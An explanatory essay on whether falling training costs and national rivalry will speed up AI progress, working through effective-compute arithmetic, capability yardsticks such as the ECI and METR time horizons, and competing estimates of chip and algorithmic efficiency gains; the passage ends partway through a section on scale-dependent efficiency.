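# Will cheaper training and national rivalry speed up AI progress?

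## What does it mean for AI progress to speed up?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since 2020, mainly because developers have trained their models with far more computing power and have learned to use it more efficiently. A level of ability that is very expensive for one laboratory to reach costs its imitators much less a year or two later. Over the same years, the United States and China have come to treat AI as a contest. Many people conclude that if training keeps getting cheaper and the two countries are racing each other, progress must accelerate.

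The forecast contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that cheaper training makes progress faster. Training was also getting cheaper last year and the year before, and the progress of those years already includes the benefit. Predicting acceleration therefore requires evidence either that costs have started to fall faster than before, or that low costs now trigger something new, such as a wave of spending or competitors that would not otherwise have come.

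The other claim is that national rivalry makes progress faster. Supporting it requires showing that progress is faster than it would be without the rivalry, when companies would still seek profits and researchers would still seek results. Even if rivalry does raise the pace, it won't make the pace keep rising unless the rivalry intensifies or its effects build up over time.

### How developers train a model

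A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set them in two stages, the older of which is pretraining. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how it works. The parameters start at random values. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A formula scores how badly the model predicted the actual next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and program code, because all of these help it predict the next token.

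*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the result of training as a predictor of text or, equivalently, a compressor, since a better predictor can store a passage in fewer bits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training program rewards successful attempts, which makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that Anthropic uses this stage to teach skills and behaviours such as solving science problems, writing code, and being a helpful and honest assistant. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, and later training lets the model access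 it.

Both stages add to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all.

Developers pay for this because the returns have been so regular. The best-known evidence is a set of graphs from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces. They show that a model's loss, its prediction error on unseen text, falls as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in the number of parameters. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage. If that percentage were ten, successive tenfold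 increases would take a loss of 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. Each step would take ten times as much compute as the one before and lower the loss by slightly less. The usual intuition is that models learn common patterns in text quickly, while a bigger model with more text can also learn rarer ones, each of which improves few predictions. But the curve is an empirical observation, and no basic principle guarantees that it will continue.

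### The arithmetic of effective compute

More compute is one way to a better model. A better method, which needs less compute for the same performance, is another. Economists of AI put the two on one scale with a piece of bookkeeping:

**effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency**

Spending is what a developer pays for computing in a training run, and price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar spent on chips buys. Together they determine training compute. A longer run gets more operations out of the same chips, but the developer pays for the extra time, so it is counted under spending. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If this year's method needs a third of the compute that last year's needed, efficiency has tripled, and a run this year has three times the effective compute of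 a run of the same size last year. Effective compute has no natural unit, so analysts state it relative to a base year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 225× in two years. Growth is often easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because these add. Growth of 5× is 0.70 orders of magnitude and growth of 3× is 0.48, for a total of 1.18 a year.

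The 3× figure is an assumption for this example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives estimates from several times a year to ten or more, and describes them as very uncertain. The 5× figure is the measured rate. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise about 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar rises about 1.49×. Multiplied together, these give about 5.2×, close to the measured rate, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023.

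Higher spending adds 0.54 orders of magnitude to effective compute each year, better chips add 0.17 and better methods add 0.48. Better chips and methods are what people mean by training getting cheaper, and on these numbers they already supply a little over half of the yearly growth.

### Speed and acceleration

If chips improve 1.49× a year and methods 3×, matching the result of a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $22 million after one year, $5 million after two and just over $1 million after three. Over the same period, a developer who raises spending 3.5× a year to stay at the frontier would pay $350 million, then $1.2 billion, then $4.3 billion for a run. By the third year, repeating the original result is about ninety times cheaper and a frontier run costs more than forty times as much, but the developer's effective compute has grown by the same factor each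 year, between 15 and 16.

Progress in this example was extremely fast, but it did not accelerate. Costs fell steeply at a constant yearly rate, which was part of the trend from the start. Continuing to cut costs at that rate sustains the trend, which would slow down if costs stopped falling. Similarly, a savings account with a fixed interest rate pays more money every year even though the rate hasn't risen.

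AI progress speeds up when one of the growth rates rises and the others don't fall enough to cancel it. If methods went from improving 3× a year to 5×, while compute kept growing 5×, effective compute would grow 25× a year (1.40 orders of magnitude) instead of 15×. But if compute growth slowed to 3× at the same time, effective compute would still grow 15× a year. A large fall in training costs is therefore weak evidence of acceleration unless we also know how spending changed.

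A single big discovery also brings progress forward without changing the yearly rate afterwards. If a new method cut the compute needed for any given performance tenfold, once, and the old rates then resumed, everything that followed would arrive about ten months earlier, at 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. On a graph, the line would jump up and then continue at its old slope, which can look like acceleration for a while.

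Statisticians can try to tell these cases apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to the record of each of four capability measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another had one line for models before a change in training methods and a second for models after it, which allowed for both a jump and a new slope. The paper fitted each curve to the earlier data and tested how well it predicted the later data, because a flexible curve can always closely match the data used to fit it.

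### Three yardsticks

Effective compute is an input, though, and a developer can waste it. To find out whether progress has sped up, researchers have to measure what models can do, and most of the argument relies on three measures.

**Pretraining loss**, also called log-perplexity, is the most basic measure. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token in text it has not seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

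Small differences in loss matter. GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 had losses of about 0.99 and 0.91 on OpenAI's test text, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token, but GPT-4 was much more useful than that difference suggests.

Loss has the advantage that no ceiling is near and nobody has to write exam questions. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out two weaknesses. Scores depend on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens, so it is hard to compare different companies' models. Loss also covers only pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

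**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** starts from the other end, with the finished model's results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Any single benchmark is useful for a short time only. Early models all score near zero, later ones all score near 100%, and neither end of the range can separate a good model from a better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching many benchmarks together. They assumed that each model has one capability number, C, that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α, and that

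score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a steepness of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, two units better 88%, three units better 95%. Equal steps in capability thus give shrinking steps in score near the top, which is why progress on an old benchmark seems to stall. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known results, 1,324 of them in the original paper, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test, so long as there is enough overlap.

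The index's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the published index by fixing two models' scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It intends the scale to be linear, so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. How linear the scale is depends on the assumed S-curve, because a different curve would space the models differently. Ho and colleagues call the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability false but useful. They found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

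Two models can have about the same loss but very different ECI scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had about the same pretraining loss, and that much of the difference between them came from reinforcement learning. Their ECI scores differ by about 18 points. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in 19 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year.

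**The time horizon**, devised by the evaluation organisation METR, has the most intuitive unit. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take people with the relevant expertise. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP interview with one of the researchers, gives examples: picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes seconds, writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network that someone has deliberately scrambled takes about eight hours. A model does well on the short tasks and badly on the long ones. Its time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes rather than how long the model works, at which it succeeds half the time.

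In 2025 Rein put the trend over the previous five or six years at one doubling every seven months, or about 3.3× a year. By this measure, that is a constant speed, even though each doubling adds more hours than the last. Progress would be accelerating if the doubling time shrank from seven months to four, which would mean growth of 8× a year.

### Why the same progress can look straight or curved

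Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores (C) with METR's time horizons for the same models and found a close fit to the formula time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), in minutes. (C is in the paper's original units, in which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.) They also found that the frontier score rose by about 0.55 units a year. Starting from GPT-4's score, these two results give the following path.

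| Year | Capability score | Time horizon | Horizon gained in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

The second and third columns describe the same imaginary models, but the second plots as a straight line and the third as a curve that keeps getting steeper. Although the horizon multiplies by 7.6 every year, someone who saw only the third column might conclude that progress was speeding up. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of time horizons before it looks for acceleration, so that steady doubling plots as a straight line.

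Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of time horizons are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A series of models that improved steadily would lengthen its horizon quickly at first and then appear to slow.

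Errors in the human timings do less harm, because the growth rate is what matters here, and it stays the same if every horizon is off by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. However, METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that the analysis could not test and that could change the growth rate.

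Under a power law, constant growth in effective compute lowers the loss by a constant percentage each year, so a graph of loss against time should gradually flatten. A straight line would therefore hint at acceleration, and a steepening one would be stronger evidence. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found a steepening in 13 OpenAI models, with a break in February 2026, whereas Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the ECI frontier runs from late 2024 to June 2026 without a break. The two findings are compatible because the loss figures cover one company's pretraining, while the ECI frontier covers the best public model from any company after all of its training.

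## How fast is the cost of training to a given level falling?

Researchers can measure fairly well how fast computing is getting cheaper. Published central estimates of the yearly gain from better methods vary widely, from about 3× to 60×, largely because they measure different things.

### Chips

The 1.49× yearly gain in chip performance per dollar used earlier comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. It describes the chips customers bought each quarter, which are usually not the best value available. Epoch AI divides the total computing speed of all the units sold, across 24 kinds of chip, by their total cost. Chips work with numbers of different lengths, so the calculation multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers.

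On this measure, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters rises 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

The quarterly figures are far from smooth. The table below, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, compares them with the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that followed it.

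| Quarter | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mid-2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.33 |

An individual chip's value for money changes little while it is on sale. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and Epoch assumes a constant price for every other chip. Nearly all the improvement comes when buyers switch to a new generation. Blackwell chips offer 1.7 to 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, so the average across chips bought more than doubled as buyers switched to them. Chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024, but that overstates the longer-run trend because the average had barely moved between early 2023 and mid-2024.

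Over a longer period, hardware seems to have become cheaper at a steady rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a gain of 49% a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled every five years. Those rates imply that performance per dollar rose by about 41% a year.

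These are peak speeds from specification sheets, so a training run may not get the full gain. The same study found that the chips' memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch data, doubled only about every 3.3 years, and a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

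### Better methods, 2012 to 2023

Researchers have to infer the effect of better methods from the models that used them. The standard attempt is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text, publication date and loss on one of three standard collections of text. Later models had lower losses, but they were also bigger and were trained on more text, so the paper had to separate the effect of scale from the effect of method.

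They started from a scaling law of the kind that developers use to plan training runs:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The paper then added time to the formula by replacing N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication date:

effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

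A billion-parameter model from 2020 counts as larger than one from 2015. Fitting the model gives the growth rates a and b that best account for the losses in the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so adding a and b gives the growth rate of effective compute at a fixed amount of actual compute.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved an estimated every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× a year, which most people round to 3×. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3× a year down to 1.8×. The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. The team tried around 90 versions and ranked them by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit. The ten best together gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

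Scale contributed more than better methods did to the improvement in language models. The paper estimates that between 2014 and 2023, better methods were equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while training compute itself grew about a million-fold. Scale therefore accounts for roughly six of the ten orders of magnitude of combined growth. In a second calculation, larger models and more text accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and methods for 5% to 40%. This calculation used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The methods' share shrank over time as developers began to spend heavily on compute. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was by itself equivalent to about a 7-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of average progress in methods.

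The paper also tested for acceleration by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year, using each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the chosen year in every case, but much faster only when that year was 2017. With so little data, the test could easily have missed a modest speed-up.

There are good reasons not to rely on the 22,000-fold figure. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain close to that size, because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough to make one possible. Methods also improved as scale increased, so the formula can easily attribute gains from one to the other. "Methods" also includes better training text, which the calculation cannot separate from better algorithms.

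### Why the 3× figure has come under pressure

Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since given a much higher estimate. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho put progress at around 10× a year, with 80% confidence that the true figure is between 2× and 50×, and said the guess might change from day to day. The estimate rose mainly because the 2024 paper covers only pretraining. It stops in 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models were equivalent to a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on science and mathematics benchmarks.

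Other criticism suggests the figure could be too high. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods on a given date. This is plainly untrue, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result badly in either direction. According to Ho, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one. A recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate of 3× but widened the interval to 1.5×–64×.

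Ho and colleagues also tried again in 2025 with the benchmark-based capability score C described earlier, which includes some of the benefit of later training. Their model was

C = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys and b is everything else, which they attribute to better methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

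The estimate depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability rises with compute and was estimated from only twelve models. If k is low, better methods must account for most of the improvement, and the estimate rises sharply. The Llama 2 family alone implies 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 family alone implies 20×. The paper could not explain the gap.

Comparing two models trained with similar compute avoids most of this statistical modeling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Epoch AI used the compute that earlier GPT models needed for each score to estimate that training efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year. This comparison covers only one pair of models and one exam, but with the other evidence it makes a rate of several times a year hard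 to doubt. That rate may not hold without growth in scale, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found much smaller gains for small models than for large ones.

### Catching up with an existing model

All these studies try to describe how quickly methods improve. A narrower quantity, catch-up progress, is the yearly fall in the compute or money needed to match a level of ability that someone has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher, measured it for models released from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI.)

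Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute for that threshold. The average fall, weighted by Scher's judgement of how much each threshold should count, was 57× a year, which the title rounds up. The median was 16×. The compute needed to match a given model halves about every two months at the average rate and every three months at the median.

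The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model beat the older one on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, a fall of roughly 40× a year in the compute needed to reach a given level. But the newer model cost more to run, because it reasons at length before answering and so produced many more tokens, and this offset some of the saving from cheaper training.

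That trade partly explains why the estimate is so much higher than 3×. Using benchmark scores instead of loss also counts the gains from later training, but the compute figures mostly leave that training out. Scher thinks it added little compute for most of these models.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises the figure further. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, and needed 3% of its training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, so a developer gets this saving only if it can already use the stronger model. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, and distillation can't take other developers past the level of the model they learn from. Developers who are catching up can therefore progress very fast while the frontier moves much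 more slowly.

Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of later models, because developers train towards popular tests and test questions leak into training text over time. A small new model could then match a large old one's scores without being as capable.

Readers of Scher's analysis objected mainly that its trend lines were unstable. The slopes ran from 2× a year at one threshold to 30,000× at another, and some lines were based on two models released weeks apart. Epoch AI's essay describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

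One critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, large models whose developers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so that any successor would look efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the objection but still distrusted the method. For one level of ability, Scher expected the required compute to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic expected about 13-fold. They disagreed much more about the quality of the evidence than about the likely answer, and both thought 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

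The longest reliable trend line in Scher's data deserves more weight than the headline rate. It runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 through eight record-holders to July 2025, and falls by 8.6× a year. The lines for lower thresholds also start with GPT-4, but they begin too high because the dataset lacks the weaker models that probably reached those levels first. The lines for higher thresholds cover a year or less. A rate near 10× a year is therefore easier to defend than one near 60×, and it agrees with Ho's revised guess.

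The estimates of 3× for the years to 2023 and 16× for the years since don't show that costs have begun to fall faster, because the first is based on pretraining loss and the second on the test scores of finished models, including distilled ones. Ho thinks a speed-up in recent years is possible but doesn't know what the full rate was before. In Scher's data, starting the analysis in July 2024 instead of March 2023 barely changes the median.

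### The price of running a model

Some of the largest reported drops in AI costs are for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions was falling by 40× a year.

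Those are prices per token, and recent models use many more tokens for each answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time, for prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Using only the models that offered the best value when they appeared, they estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7 a year on a mathematics test. The estimate for a software benchmark was 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

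The paper also tried to isolate how much of the fall in prices came from better methods. A seller with little competition can charge well above cost, so a falling price may only reflect a shrinking profit margin. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of computing. Prices for those models fell about 4.6× a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. After allowing for cheaper chips, the fall was about 3× a year, or 3.1× using Epoch AI's newer 49% figure for chips.

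The result depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all the open-weight models in the sample, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the confidence interval includes a rise. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the other models' developers had other aims, such as speed. The larger figure is the relevant one for a buyer who always picks the cheapest adequate model.

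Roodman and Bye (2026) extend the record to mid-2026 in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought*. They find that the price of a given level of performance fell 13× a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. One of OpenAI's o3 models, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

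The price in that example fell much faster than average because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. The rate is about 75× a year at first and 4.7× two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability before competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar contrast, with prices falling 31× a year for the highest science scores and 1.7× for the lowest. On coarser evidence, Roodman and Bye think the 13× average goes back to late 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 fully available. That would mean prices have fallen at roughly the same pace for five years.

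A reader of the article pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so part of the fall may come from investors subsidising customers. Another noted that useful work also requires retries and human checking, which probably get cheaper more slowly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so some of the measured fall may not carry over to real work.

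These prices don't translate directly into training costs. Smaller models are usually cheaper to train and run. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that running costs rise in proportion to the number of parameters, while training compute rises with the square of that number. If the whole 3× gain came from smaller models trained in the usual way, the compute needed to train them would have fallen 9×. But a developer can also improve a small model by training it on far more text than usual or by distilling a large one, which lowers running costs while the total training cost stays the same or rises. Faster software for serving customers also lowers the price of an answer without making training cheaper.

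*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats it as reassuring that the 3.2× estimate for running models on the science test is so close to the 3× estimate for pretraining, and gives the running figure half the weight in its combined estimate of efficiency progress. The match is mildly reassuring because the two numbers come from different data, but it could also be a coincidence, since running costs and training costs are only loosely connected.

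In the same price records, the price of reaching any fixed score fell, but the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time rose 3× to 18× a year because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question.

### What a $100 million result costs later

The earlier example of a $100 million training run assumed that methods improve 3× a year. The next table keeps that example's 1.49× figure for chips but varies the figure for methods.

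| Yearly gain from methods | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's 2026 range) | $34 million | $11 million |
| 3× (pretraining, 2012–2023) | $22 million | $5 million |
| 10× (Ho's 2026 best guess) | $6.7 million | $450,000 |
| 16× (Scher's median) | $4.2 million | $180,000 |
| 60× (Scher's headline) | $1.1 million | $13,000 |

The highest and lowest costs in the table differ by a factor of 30 after one year and 900 after two. In the lower rows, hardware progress has little effect on the cost. If better methods cut the cost by a factor of 16 a year, a complete halt in hardware progress would raise the cost after one year only from $4.2 million to $6.3 million, an increase far smaller than the uncertainty about methods.

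The $13,000 in the bottom corner is unrealistic because it assumes that the 60× rate, which is heavily influenced by lines covering less than a year, would continue for a second year at the same level of ability. The price of running models at a given level falls much more slowly as that level ages, and the one long line in Scher's data fell at 8.6× a year. At that rate, with the gain from chips included, the two-year cost would be about $600,000.

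Even this covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of any stronger model that supplied the training data. A company that has already paid for these can match an old result for about the lower figures. A developer trying to reach a new level has no stronger model to copy, so its costs fall at a rate closer to those in the upper rows.

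## Do efficiency gains come from new ideas or from larger scale?

Most estimates of how much better methods improve training efficiency each year assume that a method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Some methods do, but others save only a little in a small run and nearly all of the compute in a huge one. A developer who adopts one of these methods and then keeps building bigger models will seem to get more efficient every year, even without any new ideas.

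The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. Suppose compute at the frontier stopped growing. If methods improve 3× a year regardless of scale, effective compute would still grow 27-fold in three years. But if half of that improvement (counted in orders of magnitude) came from old methods giving larger gains at larger scale, that half would stop too, and the three-year gain would be about fivefold.

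### Taking the improvements out

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT led by Hans Gundlach tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

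| Modern component | Older or simpler one | Compute saved by the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of adjustments | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

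Even these modest figures overstate how much the components help. When the team reverted four of them together (all but AdamW), the model needed only 1.33× as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55×. The old parts seem to work better with one another than with modern parts, so reverting only one causes an extra loss of efficiency.

Going back to an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer, reduced efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at this scale. The team then added estimates from other research for improvements they could not easily test, such as better training text and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still under 100×, so something else had to account for the rest of the 22,000×.

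### A method that gets better as the run gets bigger

The answer the team proposes is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best results. First they subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The remainder falls as follows, where C is training compute in operations:

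LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Ten times as much compute cuts the LSTM's remaining loss by 14% and the transformer's by 19%, even though their exponents look similar. Setting the two formulas equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer.

| Transformer's compute | Remaining loss | LSTM compute for the same loss | Transformer's saving |
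|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14× |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62× |
| 10^20 | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280× |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300× |

From the first row to the last, the saving grows about 4.5-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute because the two curves have different slopes, not because of any new invention.

The second large gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided extra compute between model size and training text. The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues had led them to spend most of it on bigger models. Under its formula, a tenfold increase in compute meant about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, so that each rises about 3.2-fold. The error made little difference at the scales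 where Kaplan's team had worked. By the MIT team's formula, correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at the 2023 level of about 10^22, and 18 at 10^24. Those figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's formula and then switched to Hoffmann's, which is unclear for many models.

At 2023 levels of compute, the estimated efficiency gains since the LSTM come to about 3,360×. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the rebalancing 3.7, and everything else together 2.6. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the progress, and the value of both depends on scale.

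The yearly rate of progress then depends on the model chosen for comparison. The paper considers a hypothetical series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but otherwise identical. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers and so shows no progress against them. The comparison with ordinary transformers is the useful one for forecasting today's models, because no frontier developer will be choosing between a transformer and an LSTM.

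### How far to trust the extrapolation

The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips that were already several years old. Anson Ho, whose own 3× estimate is in question, accepts in an essay for Epoch AI that scale-dependent methods probably explain much of it. But he objects that the paper projects its curves across five orders of magnitude of compute that nobody tested. Over that range, small errors in slope lead to large errors in the projection. In the paper's check, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moved the total from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations held fixed.

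The MIT team may also have tuned its models too little to measure scaling accurately. It tried eight learning rates at each size and left most other settings alone, and it acknowledges that a more thorough search might find that LSTMs scale better than its curve suggests. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried hundreds of combinations of training settings on transformers of 4 to 34 million parameters, about the size of the MIT team's models. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law. One emerged with 64, and it became accurate only with 256.

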